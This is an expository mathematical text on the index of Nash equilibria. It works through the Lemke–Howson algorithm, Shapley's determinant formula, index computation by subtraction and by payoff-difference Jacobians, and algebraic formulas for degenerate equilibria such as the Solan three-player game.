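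The algorithm drops the requirement that a player's probabilities sum to 1. In the Battle of the Sexes, describe player 1's strategy by two nonnegative numbers x_L and x_R. Player 2 then gets x_L from ℓ and 3x_R from r, and we require both payoffs to be at most 1. The allowed points form a rectangle. Player 2's numbers y_ℓ and y_r form another rectangle, with 3y_ℓ ≤ 1 and y_r ≤ 1. Dividing a player's two numbers by their sum turns them back into probabilities. (In games with negative payoffs, one first adds a constant to make the payoffs positive, which leaves best replies unchanged.)

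Each corner of a rectangle is labeled with pure strategies. One of the player's own strategies is a label if its number is 0, meaning the player does not use it. An opponent's strategy is a label if it gives a payoff of exactly 1, which makes it a best reply. A pair of corners that together have all four labels is an equilibrium, because every pure strategy is then either unused or a best reply. The one exception is the pair in which all numbers are 0, which has all four labels but does not correspond to any probabilities. It serves as an artificial starting point.

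| Pair | (x_L, x_R) | Labels | (y_ℓ, y_r) | Labels | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial start | (0, 0) | L, R | (0, 0) | ℓ, r | −1 |
| (L, ℓ) | (1, 0) | R, ℓ | (1/3, 0) | L, r | +1 |
| (R, r) | (0, 1/3) | L, r | (0, 1) | R, ℓ | +1 |
| Mixed | (1, 1/3) | ℓ, r | (1/3, 1) | L, R | −1 |

The algorithm starts by dropping a label, for example L. From the artificial start, player 1 moves away from x_L = 0 along the edge of the rectangle that keeps label R, and arrives at (1, 0). This corner has label ℓ, which player 2's corner also has. Player 2 therefore drops ℓ, moves along the edge that keeps r, and arrives at (1/3, 0), which has the missing label L. All four labels are present again, so the algorithm has found the equilibrium (L, ℓ).

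Larger games work the same way but may take many more steps. Each move adds one label. If that is the missing label, the algorithm stops. Otherwise the label is now a duplicate, and the next move drops the older copy. In a nondegenerate game, the next move is always uniquely determined. The path cannot return to a pair it has already visited, because that pair would need an extra way in. There are finitely many pairs, so the path must end, and it can end only at another pair with all the labels.

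The procedure can also start from an equilibrium. Dropping L from (R, r) moves player 1 to (1, 1/3), then player 2 to (1/3, 1). Together these points represent the mixed equilibrium. The bonus for L traced the same path. In the first move, player 2 plays r with certainty while the probability of L rises from 0 to 3/4. In the second, the probability of r falls from 1 to 3/4. So for the missing label L, one path joins the artificial start to (L, ℓ) and another joins (R, r) to the mixed equilibrium.

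Shapley proved in 1974 that the two ends of every such path have opposite signs. To define the signs, we treat a pair of corners as one corner of a four-dimensional polytope, where four inequalities hold with equality. Each inequality has an outward-pointing vector at right angles to its boundary, and we write the four vectors as the columns of a matrix in the order of their labels L, R, ℓ, r. For the four rows of the table, the determinants of this matrix are 1, −3, −3 and 9. The index is the sign of the determinant, reversed if necessary so that the artificial start has index −1.

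The signs alternate because two operations along the path each change the sign of the determinant. The first is moving along an edge, which keeps three of the four inequalities and replaces the one in the missing label's column. The edge runs away from the old boundary and into the new one, so the determinant changes sign. At the next corner, two inequalities share the duplicate label, one in that label's column and the other in the missing label's column. The path arrived by adding the one in the missing label's column and leaves by dropping the other, so the two must swap columns before the next move. This swap changes the sign back. Every edge, including the last, therefore begins with the sign the path started with and ends with the opposite sign.

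The indices at the two ends of each path cancel, so the indices of all the equilibria and the artificial start add up to 0. The artificial start has index −1, so the indices of the equilibria add up to +1. Wilson and Govindan proved that the index from any suitable map agrees with Shapley's, so this result also holds for the index defined earlier.

A path from the artificial start always ends at an equilibrium of index +1. In the Battle of the Sexes, dropping L or ℓ leads to (L, ℓ), and dropping R or r leads to (R, r), so no starting label leads to the mixed equilibrium. *Enumerating the Nash equilibria of rank 1-games* (2007) gives a similar example from a very special class of games. The game has three equilibria, but the four possible starting labels lead to only two of them.

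Other methods that follow a path from a known starting point also end at an equilibrium with index +1. One starts with players who choose uniformly at random and makes them gradually more sensitive to payoffs. At the start there is only one equilibrium, with index +1, and for almost every game the path from it leads to a Nash equilibrium with the same index.

Shapley's *A Note on the Lemke-Howson Algorithm* presents the algorithm as both an elementary proof that equilibria exist and an efficient way to compute one. The algorithm is usually fast, but in 2006 Savani and von Stengel constructed games on which the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of strategies.

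Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, asked whether finding an equilibrium of index +1 is harder than finding any equilibrium. Both problems are equivalent to searches in a network of one-way paths that is too large to list, given the start of one path. Finding any equilibrium is as hard as finding another start or end of a path, which is PPAD-complete. Finding one of index +1 is as hard as finding the end of a path, which is PPADS-complete. The correspondence is natural if every Lemke–Howson path runs from its −1 end to its +1 end.

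Requiring the search to find an end cannot make it easier and may make it harder. Nobody has found a way to reduce the search with this requirement to the one without it, and a result from 1998 rules out any method that treats the network as a black box. Finding the particular equilibrium that a given Lemke–Howson path leads to is PSPACE-complete, which is harder still as far as anyone knows.

### How many equilibria a game can have

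Wilson's oddness theorem follows from this sum. Let a be the number of equilibria with index −1 in a generic game. Then a + 1 equilibria have index +1, so the total is 2a + 1, which is odd. Gül and colleagues showed that at most a + 1 of these equilibria are pure. The Battle of the Sexes attains this bound, with two pure equilibria and one mixed.

Pure equilibria are easy to spot in a table, so the bound is most useful for working out how many mixed equilibria a game must have. A generic game with k pure equilibria has at least k − 1 mixed ones, and may have many more. Govindan and colleagues discuss a game in which each player has three strategies and both get 10 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. It has three pure equilibria, so the bound requires at least two mixed ones, but it has four, one for each pair of strategies and one that uses all three.

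Shapley's pairing also limits the total number of equilibria. If an edge joins two corners of the polytope that have all the labels, that edge is a complete Lemke–Howson path, so the corners have opposite signs. Two such corners with the same sign are therefore never neighbours, which limits how many of them the polytope can have. *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2024) uses the pairing to bound the number of equilibria in two-player games.

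A nongeneric game need not have an odd number of equilibria. The game with t = 1 in von Schemde's family has exactly two, a strict one with index +1 and another with index 0. If all payoffs are 0, every profile is an equilibrium, and the profiles form a single component with index +1. The sum theorem still implies that at least one component has positive index, but that index need not be +1. Govindan and colleagues note that some games have only isolated equilibria, none of which has index +1.

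### Finding an index by subtraction

The sum theorem is also the most common way to compute an index. If we know all the components and the index of every component but one, the remaining index is +1 minus the sum of the others. This calculation gave the index of 0 for the Out segment of the entry game.

The three-strategy matching game has three pure equilibria, which are strict and contribute +3 to the sum. In an equilibrium where both players mix the same two strategies equally, each of those strategies has a payoff of 5 and the third has a payoff of 0. The third is an inferior reply, so we can delete it without changing the index. This leaves a two-strategy matching game, whose mixed equilibrium has index −1. The three equilibria of this kind contribute −3. Since all the indices add up to +1, we can find the index of the remaining equilibrium, in which both players mix all three strategies,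 without computing a determinant. It is 1 − 3 + 3 = +1.

If the list used for the subtraction is incomplete, the index of anything missing is added to the answer. In the matching game, someone who overlooked one of the two-strategy equilibria would get 0 for the last index, which must be a mistake because a regular equilibrium cannot have index 0. Someone who overlooked two of them would get 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which has the wrong sign but is a possible index. Overlooking a component of index 0 does not change the answer.

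A missed equilibrium is harder to notice when a component is larger than a point, because the index of such a component can be any integer. Suppose that staying out of the entry game pays 0.9 instead of 2. The strict equilibrium (In-L, ℓ) remains, as does a segment of equilibria in which player 1 stays out, now with player 2 playing r with probability between 0.7 and 0.9. If these were the only components, the segment would again have index 0. But In-R pays 1 against r, which is more than 0.9, so (In-R, r) is a second strict equilibrium. The segment's index is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Missing (In-R, r) would matter because a component of index −1 cannot vanish when payoffs change slightly, whereas the original segment, which had index 0, did.

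We can list all equilibria of a nondegenerate two-player game by checking each combination of pure strategies the players might use. In each equilibrium, both players use the same number of pure strategies, and once we fix which ones they use, linear equations determine the probabilities. There are 19 combinations to check when each player has three strategies, and 184,755 when each has ten. In the matching game, seven of the 19 combinations give equilibria.

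## Computing the index of strict and other regular equilibria

Finding an index by subtraction requires a complete list of the equilibria. The index of most equilibria can also be calculated directly, without finding the others. A strict equilibrium always has index +1. For any other regular equilibrium, the index is the sign of a determinant of payoff differences.

### Strict equilibria

At a strict equilibrium, each player uses one pure strategy, and any other strategy would give that player a strictly lower payoff. The unused strategies are therefore inferior replies, and we can delete them without changing the index. The remaining game has only one strategy profile, which is its only equilibrium. Since the indices of a game's equilibrium components sum to +1, a strict equilibrium has index +1.

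The displacement gives the same answer if we choose the right Nash map. In the Battle of the Sexes, the Gül–Pearce–Stacchetti map sends every profile near (L, ℓ) to (L, ℓ), so the Jacobian of the displacement is the identity matrix. The same is true near any strict equilibrium. The map adds each pure strategy's payoff to its probability, and it returns a player's pure strategy s whenever the sum for s exceeds each of that player's other sums by at least 1. At a strict equilibrium where the payoff from s is at least m > 0 higher than from any alternative, s has probability 1 and the alternatives have probability 0, so the sum for s is larger by at least 1 + m. Payoffs and probabilities are continuous, so the difference stays above 1 at all nearby profiles. The map therefore sends every nearby profile to the equilibrium, and the determinant of the Jacobian is 1.

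The index cannot be computed here from the determinant for Nash's own map. In the Battle of the Sexes, suppose player 2 plays ℓ and player 1 plays L with probability 0.99. The payoff from L is 3, which is 0.03 more than player 1's average, so the map raises the probability of L to 1.02/1.03, or about 0.9903. This is only 3% of the remaining distance to the equilibrium, and from 0.999 the map would cover only 0.3%. The displacement shrinks faster than the distance, so all its first derivatives at the equilibrium are 0, and so is the determinant. The index under Nash's map is still +1, as it is under every Nash map.

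### Mixed equilibria and payoff differences

A regular equilibrium has no unused best replies, so for a mixed equilibrium we can also begin by deleting every unused strategy. The equilibrium is completely mixed in the game that remains.

1. Choose one of each player's strategies as a reference.
2. For each of the player's other strategies, write down the payoff of the reference strategy minus the payoff of that strategy. At the equilibrium all these differences are 0.
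3. Write the probability of each reference strategy as 1 minus the player's other probabilities. There are now as many unknowns as differences.
4. Form the Jacobian, putting the difference for each strategy in the same position as that strategy's probability. The index is the sign of the determinant at the equilibrium.

Pahl proves that these differences give the correct index by gradually simplifying Nash's map near the equilibrium. The first step replaces the gains with payoff differences, which may be negative, and the second removes the division that makes the probabilities sum to 1. No new fixed point appears nearby during either step. The final map takes each strategy's probability and adds that strategy's payoff minus the reference payoff. The displacement is the profile minus its image, so it equals the reference payoff minus the strategy's payoff.

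In the Battle of the Sexes, take L and ℓ as references, and let x be the probability of R and q the probability of r. The differences are

- L minus R: 3(1 − q) − q = 3 − 4q;
- ℓ minus r: (1 − x) − 3x = 1 − 4x.

Both are 0 at the mixed equilibrium, x = 1/4 and q = 3/4. The Jacobian has rows (0, −4) and (−4, 0), so its determinant is −16 and the index is −1.

Reversing the order of subtraction in both differences changes the sign of the determinant twice and leaves it at −16, so this example can't be used to detect that mistake. Reversing only one of them gives +16 and the wrong index. When the number of differences is odd, reversing all of them also changes the sign, as in a game where three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 for matching player 2, player 2 gets 1 for matching player 3, and player 3 gets 1 for choosing differently from player 1. All other payoffs are 0.

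If player 1 chose heads for certain, player 3 would choose tails, player 2 would copy player 3, and player 1 would then prefer tails. Every other pure choice leads to a similar contradiction. So all three players must be indifferent, which requires each of them to choose heads with probability 1/2. This is the only equilibrium, so its index must be +1. With heads as the reference and t₁, t₂ and t₃ as the probabilities of tails, the payoff differences are 1 − 2t₂, 1 − 2t₃ and 2t₁ − 1. The Jacobian has rows (0, −2, 0), (0, 0, −2) and (2, 0, 0), and its determinant is 8, which has the same sign as the index. Reversing all three differences would give −8.

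If player 3 also wants to match, the third difference becomes 1 − 2t₁ and the determinant becomes −8. The mixed equilibrium then has index −1. The two strict equilibria, in which all three players make the same choice, each have index +1, so the indices sum to +1.

### Shapley's formula

For two players there is a shorter calculation. Let k be the number of pure strategies that each player uses in the equilibrium. Let A and B be the payoff tables of players 1 and 2, keeping only the rows and columns for those strategies. Then

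index = (−1)^(k+1) × the sign of det A · det B.

Kontogiannis and colleagues state Shapley's formula in this form for games with positive payoffs. Both players must use the same number of strategies, so that A and B are square. A and B must also have nonzero determinants, and no unused strategy may be a best reply.

In a nondegenerate game with positive payoffs, every equilibrium meets these conditions. Suppose player 1 uses i strategies and player 2 uses j. Player 1's i strategies are all best replies to player 2's mixture, and nondegeneracy allows at most j best replies to a mixture of j strategies, so i is at most j. Exchanging the players shows that j is at most i. The two numbers are therefore equal, and neither player can have an additional best reply that goes unused. (Authors define nondegeneracy in various ways, and von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*,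 proves several of the definitions equivalent.)

The formula comes from the determinants used to assign signs to the endpoints of Lemke–Howson paths. Each unused strategy contributes a column whose only nonzero entry is −1, as every strategy does at the artificial start. The used strategies contribute a block matrix whose off-diagonal blocks are A and the transpose of B, with zeros elsewhere, and its determinant is (−1)^k · det A · det B. The artificial start has index −1, so the index of the equilibrium is minus the sign of this determinant.

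In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and player 2 pays player 1 one unit if the choices match and receives one unit if they do not. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each side with probability 1/2, so its index is +1. If x and q are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose tails, the payoff from heads minus the payoff from tails is 2 − 4q for player 1 and 4x − 2 for player 2. The Jacobian of these differences has rows (0, −4) and (4, 0), and its determinant, 16, is positive, which confirms the index.

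Shapley's formula gives no answer for these payoffs, because both tables have determinant 0. Adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs does not change the game, but it does change the determinants:

| Added to player 1's payoffs | Added to player 2's payoffs | det A | det B | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | −8 | +1 (correct) |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 4 | −1 (wrong) |

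In the last row, player 2 has payoff −2 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is a natural way to describe the game, but it gives a wrong result, and the error is not visible in the calculation.

Kontogiannis and colleagues also give a version of the formula that works for any payoffs. Add to A a row of 1s at the bottom and a column of −1s on the right, with 0 in the corner, and call the determinant of this larger matrix Δ(A). Adding a constant to every payoff in A leaves Δ(A) unchanged, because we can undo the addition by subtracting a multiple of the last column from the others. The general formula is

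index = (−1)^(k+1) × the sign of Δ(A) · Δ(B).

The determinant of the payoff-difference Jacobian equals (−1)^(k+1) · Δ(A) · Δ(B), as one can see by subtracting the reference row from the other rows of A, and the reference column from the other columns. When k = 2, Δ(A) is the sum of the two diagonal payoffs minus the sum of the other two. In the Battle of the Sexes this is 4 for both players, so the determinant is −4 · 4 = −16, as before. In matching pennies it is 4 for player 1 and −4 for player 2, so the determinant is 16.

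If player 1's expected payoff at the equilibrium is u, then det A = u · Δ(A), and the same holds for player 2. Shapley's formula therefore gives the right sign when the two equilibrium payoffs are both positive or both negative, the wrong sign when they have opposite signs, and no result when either is 0. The sign is wrong in the last row of the table, where player 1's expected payoff is 1 and player 2's is −1.

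Individual payoffs can be 0 as long as the equilibrium payoffs are positive. *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* gives an easily checked sufficient condition for this: no payoff is negative, and for each pure strategy of the opponent, the player has some reply with a positive payoff.

The larger matrix is also useful for finding the equilibrium. Multiplying it by the list of player 2's probabilities followed by the payoff u gives a list of zeros followed by a 1. Solving these equations gives both the probabilities and u, so anyone who finds equilibria by checking combinations of strategies has already done most of the computation needed for their indices. If the payoffs are rational numbers, the probabilities at a regular equilibrium are too, and a computer can find the sign of the determinant without rounding.

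### The seven equilibria of a coordination game

In the three-strategy matching game, where both players get 10 for a match, we found the index of the completely mixed equilibrium by subtraction. Shapley's formula gives the indices of all seven equilibria directly. When both players use the same k strategies in equilibrium, A and B are both 10 times the k × k identity matrix, so their determinants are positive and the index is (−1)^(k+1).

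| Strategies each player mixes | Number of equilibria | Payoff to each player | det A · det B | Index of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 10,000 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 10/3 | 1,000,000 | +1 |

The payoff differences give the same sign for the completely mixed equilibrium. With the first strategy as the reference, let y₂ and y₃ be player 2's probabilities of playing the other two. Player 1's differences are 10 − 20y₂ − 10y₃ and 10 − 10y₂ − 20y₃, and player 2's have the same form in player 1's probabilities. Each player's differences give a 2 × 2 block with determinant 300, so the determinant of the whole Jacobian is 300² = 90,000.

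The signs also have a simple geometric pattern. In the setup of the Lemke–Howson algorithm, player 1's three numbers must lie between 0 and 1/10, so the allowed points form a cube. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026) observe in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* that every corner of this cube belongs to an equilibrium, if we include the artificial start. The artificial start is the corner where all three numbers are 0, and its index is −1. Each other corner represents the equilibrium that mixes the strategies whose numbers are 1/10. Moving along an edge adds or removes one strategy, and corners joined by an edge have opposite indices. The index is therefore +1 one step from the artificial start, −1 two steps away, and +1 at the opposite corner.

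With n strategies instead of three, the game has one equilibrium for every nonempty set of strategies, or 2ⁿ − 1 in all. For n = 4, four equilibria are pure, six mix two strategies, four mix three and one mixes all four. Their indices sum to 4 − 6 + 4 − 1 = +1.

A mixed equilibrium can thus have index +1 or −1, depending on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction, and the determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues. Non-real eigenvalues come in pairs with a positive product, so the index is −1 exactly when the number of negative real eigenvalues is odd. Since the displacement is a profile minus its image, the map pushes nearby profiles further from the equilibrium along a direction with a negative eigenvalue.

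At the mixed equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes, the eigenvalues are 4 and −4. The negative eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which both players move towards the same pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, the eigenvalues are imaginary, 4i and −4i, because one player wants to match and the other does not. At the completely mixed equilibrium of the three-strategy game, the eigenvalues are 30, 10, −10 and −30. The players can drift together towards any of the three strategies, in movements that span two independent directions. The signs of the two negative eigenvalues cancel in the determinant, so the index is +1 even though the equilibrium is unstable under natural learning processes, as Govindan and colleagues note.

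### Unused best replies and zero determinants

The index given by the formula is unreliable when an unused strategy is also a best reply, even if every determinant in the formula is positive. Von Schemde's family of games contains the following example at t = 1, shown here with 1 added to every payoff.

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Second | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The equilibrium (First, First) has index 0, but Shapley's formula with k = 1 gives it index +1. The equilibrium is not strict, because Second also gives a payoff of 1 against First. Deleting the unused strategies therefore removes a best reply, which the deletion rule does not allow.

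A game close to this one shows why approximate probabilities may not be enough to find an index. At t = 0.999, (First, First) is strict and has index +1. In the mixed equilibrium, both players choose First with probability 0.999, and the index is −1. If a numerical method reports only that both players almost always choose First, we cannot tell which of the two equilibria it has found. Kontogiannis and colleagues require an exact equilibrium in their search problem partly because an approximate one does not in general determine the index.

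Duplicate strategies cause a different problem because they can make the payoff tables non-square. In the Battle of the Sexes with the duplicate M, player 1 can mix L, M and R while player 2 mixes only ℓ and r. The payoff tables for the used strategies then have three rows and two columns, so they have no determinants until we remove M.

Adding constants to the payoffs does not help when Δ(A) or Δ(B) is 0. With two players, the equations for a completely mixed equilibrium are linear, so if Δ(A) is 0, player 2's probabilities can move along a line while player 1 remains indifferent among all strategies. The equilibrium is then part of a larger component, and only the component has an index. With three or more players, the equations can contain products of probabilities, so an equilibrium can be isolated even though its determinant is 0.

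## Isolated equilibria where the determinant is zero

E. Solan and O. N. Solan devised a three-player game with an equilibrium of this kind, and Pahl uses it to compare ways of finding the index. Imagine the players in a circle: player 2 comes after player 1, player 3 after player 2, and player 1 after player 3. Each player chooses a or b. Choosing b always pays 0. The payoff from a depends on the two neighbours:

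| Next player | Previous player | Payoff from a |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | 1 |
| a | b | 3 |
| b | a | −5 |
| b | b | 1 |

If everyone chooses a, each player gets 1 and would get 0 by switching to b, so (a, a, a) is a strict equilibrium with index +1. If everyone chooses a with probability 1/2, the four rows are equally likely and a's expected payoff is (1 + 3 − 5 + 1)/4 = 0, the same as b's. This is therefore a completely mixed equilibrium, and its index is harder to find.

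Let players 1, 2 and 3 choose a with probabilities 1/2 + z, 1/2 + x and 1/2 + y. Player 1's expected payoff from a is then 4(x − y + xy), and the other two payoffs have the same form. All three players are indifferent when

x − y + xy = 0,
y − z + yz = 0,
z − x + zx = 0.

At x = y = z = 0 the Jacobian of the left-hand sides has rows (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1). The rows add up to zero, so the determinant is 0.

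An isolated equilibrium where the determinant is zero can still have a nonzero index. In one dimension, for example, the displacements x² and x³ both have slope 0 at the origin, but x³ has index +1 because it changes sign there, while x² has index 0 because it does not.

### Changing the payoffs slightly

The usual remedy, which Govindan and Wilson describe, is to change the payoffs slightly and add up the indices of the equilibria nearby.

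Suppose every player gets a bonus of 0.01 for choosing b. The three expressions above must now equal 0.0025 instead of 0. If x = y = z, then x² = 0.0025, so x is 0.05 or −0.05. In one nearby equilibrium, everyone therefore chooses a with probability 0.45, and in another, everyone chooses a with probability 0.55. With b as the reference strategy, the determinants of the payoff differences are about 19.2 and −19.2, so the indices are +1 and −1. If there are no other equilibria nearby, the original equilibrium has index 0.

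Suppose instead that the bonus is for a. The three expressions must now equal −0.0025, and the first equation becomes

x − y = −(y² + 0.0025)/(1 + y).

The right-hand side is negative, so player 2 must choose *a* less often than player 3. By the same reasoning, player 3 must choose *a* less often than player 1, and player 1 less often than player 2. These three conditions can't all hold, so the equilibrium has vanished. An equilibrium that can vanish under arbitrarily small changes has index 0, so this one does too. McLennan's textbook *Advanced Fixed Point Theory for Economics* (2018) also constructs a perturbation that removes this equilibrium.

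The symmetry of the game made both calculations easy. In other games it may be unclear which payoffs to change, and if some equilibria remain nearby after the change, one still has to find all of them.

It is also hard to know how small the change must be. With a bonus of 1.1 for b, the game's only equilibrium is (b, b, b), with index +1, so someone who tried only this bonus would see no sign of a cancelling pair. As the bonus grows, the equilibrium at 0.55 moves towards (a, a, a) and cancels with it at a bonus of 1, while the one at 0.45 moves to (b, b, b).

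Govindan and Wilson's δ/2 rule gives a safe size for the changes once we know δ. Each point on the boundary of the neighbourhood has a largest gain available to any player, and δ is the smallest of these. Finding it means solving a separate minimisation problem for each game. In the Solan game, for example, we can use the neighbourhood in which all three probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6. At the corner where all three are 0.6, a player gets 0.04 from choosing a and 0.024 from their current mixture. The largest gain there is 0.016, so δ is at most 0.016 and the rule cannot guarantee that changes of 0.008 or more are safe.

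Even a bonus as small as 0.0001 for b moves the probabilities by 0.005, fifty times as much. Someone who searched numerically only within 0.001 of the original equilibrium would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the equilibrium had vanished.

*A vector bundle approach to Nash equilibria* (2025) describes Richard McKelvey and Andrew McLennan's upper bound on the number of completely mixed equilibria in a generic game. For three players with two strategies each, the bound is 2, so the list is complete and the equilibria at 0.45 and 0.55 are the only ones near the original. A list with fewer equilibria than the bound may still be complete, because some solutions of the equations may be complex numbers or lie outside the range of probabilities.

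One cannot infer the index from the number of nearby equilibria either. *O'Neill's Theorem for Games* (2023), by Govindan, Laraki and Pahl, shows that adding duplicate strategies and then changing payoffs slightly can produce equilibria near any chosen finite set of points in a component, with any chosen indices that sum to the component's index. In one of the paper's examples, the same profile becomes an isolated equilibrium with index +1 under one perturbation and −1 under another.

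### An algebraic formula

Pahl's method finds the absolute value of the index without changing any payoffs. It generalises a simple observation about functions of one variable.

The graph of f(x) = x − 2(x − 0.3)²(x − 0.8) touches the diagonal at 0.3. With w = x − 0.3, the displacement x − f(x) = 2(x − 0.3)²(x − 0.8) becomes −w² + 2w³. Near w = 0 the lowest-power term, −w², dominates, so the displacement is negative on both sides and the count is 0. In general, the count is 0 if the lowest power is even and +1 or −1 if it is odd.

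With several variables, there may be no single lowest power to look at. *An algebraic formula for the degree of a C^∞ map germ* (Eisenbud, Levine and Teissier, 1977) solves this problem with a formula due to Eisenbud and Levine. The formula uses three ideas from algebra.

A *power series* is like a polynomial but may have infinitely many terms, as in 1 − z + z² − z³ + …. Multiplying this series by 1 + z gives 1, so it serves as 1/(1 + z). Every power series with a nonzero constant term has a reciprocal that is also a power series. We can therefore divide z²(1 + z) by 1 + z, leaving z². This discards the root at z = −1, because only the root at 0 matters.

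The *ideal* generated by the equations p₁ = 0, …, pₙ = 0 consists of everything we can get by multiplying the p's by power series and adding the results. Every member of the ideal must be 0 wherever the equations hold.

We form the *quotient algebra* from the power series by treating every member of the ideal as 0. For −w² + 2w³ = w²(−1 + 2w), we can divide by the second factor, so w² and all higher powers are in the ideal. Every power series then reduces to the form c + dw, so the algebra has dimension 2, with 1 and w as a basis.

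An algebra can have ideals of its own, which are sets closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the algebra. Let I be an ideal in which the product of any two elements is 0 and which cannot be enlarged without losing this property. Then

absolute value of the index = dimension of the algebra − 2 × dimension of I.

In one variable, this formula reproduces the rule about even and odd powers:

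| Lowest power | Basis of the algebra | Basis of I | Absolute value of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | none | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| w² | 1, w | w | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| w³ | 1, w, w² | w² | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| w⁴ | 1, w, w², w³ | w², w³ | 4 − 4 = 0 |

With two variables, the index can take other values. The equations x² = 0 and y² = 0 give an algebra with basis 1, x, y, xy. The multiples of x form a suitable ideal with basis x, xy, so the index is 4 − 4 = 0. The equations x² − y² = 0 and 2xy = 0 give an algebra with basis 1, x, y, x². In this algebra, the square of cx + dy is (c² + d²)x², which is 0 only if c and d are both 0. The ideal I therefore contains only multiples of x², and the absolute value of the index is 4 − 2 = 2.

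The formula cannot give the sign of the index, because changing 2xy to −2xy reverses the sign but leaves the ideal the same. A second formula by Eisenbud and colleagues does give it. This formula uses a linear function φ from the algebra to the real numbers that is positive on the Jacobian determinant. The values of φ on the products of pairs of basis elements form a matrix, and the index is the number of positive eigenvalues of this matrix minus the number of negative ones.

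For x² − y² and 2xy, the determinant is 4x² + 4y², which equals 8x² in the algebra. We can therefore take φ to be the coefficient of x². The table then has eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the index is 3 − 1 = 2. If we replace 2xy with −2xy, the determinant becomes −8x², φ changes sign, and the index becomes −2.

Both formulas require an algebra of finite dimension. Pahl gives the example of (x² + y²)x and (x² + y²)y, which are both 0 only at the origin if x and y are real. The displacement points directly away from the origin, so the index is +1. But if x and y can be complex, the equations have infinitely many solutions near the origin, and the algebra has infinite dimension. The dimension is finite if the origin is isolated even among complex solutions.

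### The index of the half-half equilibrium

We can now apply the formula to the Solan game. The second and third indifference equations give

y = z/(1 + z) and x = z/(1 − z).

Both denominators have nonzero constant terms, so these divisions are allowed. Substituting into the first equation gives

x − y + xy = [z(1 + z) − z(1 − z) + z²] / ((1 − z)(1 + z)) = 3z² / ((1 − z)(1 + z)) = 0.

The factor 3/((1 − z)(1 + z)) also has a reciprocal, so we can divide by it, which leaves z² = 0. Since x and y are expressions in z, the quotient algebra has basis 1, z and dimension 2. The multiples of z form the ideal I, which has dimension 1, so the index is 2 − 2 = 0.

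The sum of the indices confirms this, provided that (a, a, a) and the half-half profile are the only equilibria. The elimination above shows that there is no other completely mixed equilibrium, since 3z² is 0 only at z = 0 and the denominators are positive for all probabilities. In any other equilibrium, at least one player uses a pure strategy, and by symmetry we can take this to be player 1.

If player 1 chooses a, then player 3 gets at least 1 from a and chooses it, and player 2 then does too, which gives the equilibrium (a, a, a). If player 1 chooses b, then player 2 gets at least 1 from a and chooses it. Player 3 would then get −5 from a, so player 3 chooses b. Player 1 would then get 3 from a, so this is not an equilibrium. The game has only two equilibria, and since (a, a, a) has index +1, the other must have index 0.

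### When the Jacobian loses one rank

The elimination worked because the Jacobian, though singular, had rank 2 out of a possible 3. Pahl calls an isolated completely mixed equilibrium *monogenic* if its Jacobian has full rank or one less than full. He proves that a monogenic equilibrium has index −1, 0 or +1. The index is 0 exactly when the equilibrium is not payoff-robust, meaning that arbitrarily small payoff changes can leave no equilibrium nearby.

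The reason is that the problem reduces to one dimension. If the n equations have rank n − 1, we can choose n − 1 of them that determine n − 1 of the unknowns near the equilibrium as functions of the remaining one, w. Substituting these into the last equation gives a single equation g(w) = 0. The function g cannot be 0 everywhere near w = 0, because the equilibrium would then lie on a curve of equilibria, so the expansion of g has a lowest power of w. The index is +1 or −1 if that power is odd, because g then changes sign, and 0 if it is even.

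A nonzero index always implies payoff-robustness. For the converse, suppose the lowest power is even and g is positive on both sides of 0. Then g(w) = −δ has no solution near 0 for any δ > 0. We can get this equation from a game by adding a small bonus or penalty to a single pure strategy, which shifts one payoff difference by a constant and leaves the others unchanged. In the Solan game, giving only player 1 a bonus for playing *a* changes the equation to 12z²/(1 − z²) = −(bonus), which has no solution.

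Pahl also shows that every isolated completely mixed equilibrium of a three-player game with two strategies per player is monogenic. In such a game, elimination leaves a fraction whose numerator has degree at most 2, so the lowest power is at most w². Therefore, if the determinant is 0 at such an equilibrium, its index is 0.

With more strategies, a monogenic equilibrium can have determinant 0 and a nonzero index. Pahl proves this using a construction from Datta's *Universality of Nash Equilibria* (2003). It works because a player's payoff differences can be any expressions that are linear in each opponent's probabilities. These expressions can't include powers such as a³ directly, but we can build such powers by using other players' probabilities to store intermediate results.

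For example, let Alice have two strategies, and Bob and Critter three each. Write a, b₁, b₂, c₁ and c₂ for the amounts by which their probabilities differ from those in a chosen completely mixed profile. Choose payoffs that give these differences:

| Player | Payoff differences |
|---|---|
| Critter | b₁ − a and b₂ − ab₁ |
| Alice | c₁ − b₂ |
| Bob | ac₁ and c₂ |

When all the differences are 0, b₁ = a, b₂ = a² and c₁ = a². Bob's first difference then becomes a³, so a = 0 and the chosen profile is the only completely mixed equilibrium. The Jacobian has rank 4 instead of 5 because ac₁ has no linear part, but a³ changes sign at 0. The index is therefore +1 or −1, and reversing the sign of ac₁ switches it. Unlike the half-half equilibrium of the Solan game, this equilibrium cannot vanish when payoffs change slightly.

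### Which integers can be an index

An isolated completely mixed equilibrium can have any integer as its index if the Jacobian has rank at least two below full. Datta derives this result from powers of complex numbers. As the complex number u = s + it goes once around 0, its power uᵐ goes around m times. The real and imaginary parts of uᵐ are polynomials in s and t (s² − t² and 2st for m = 2), and the construction turns them into the equilibrium equations of a three-player game.

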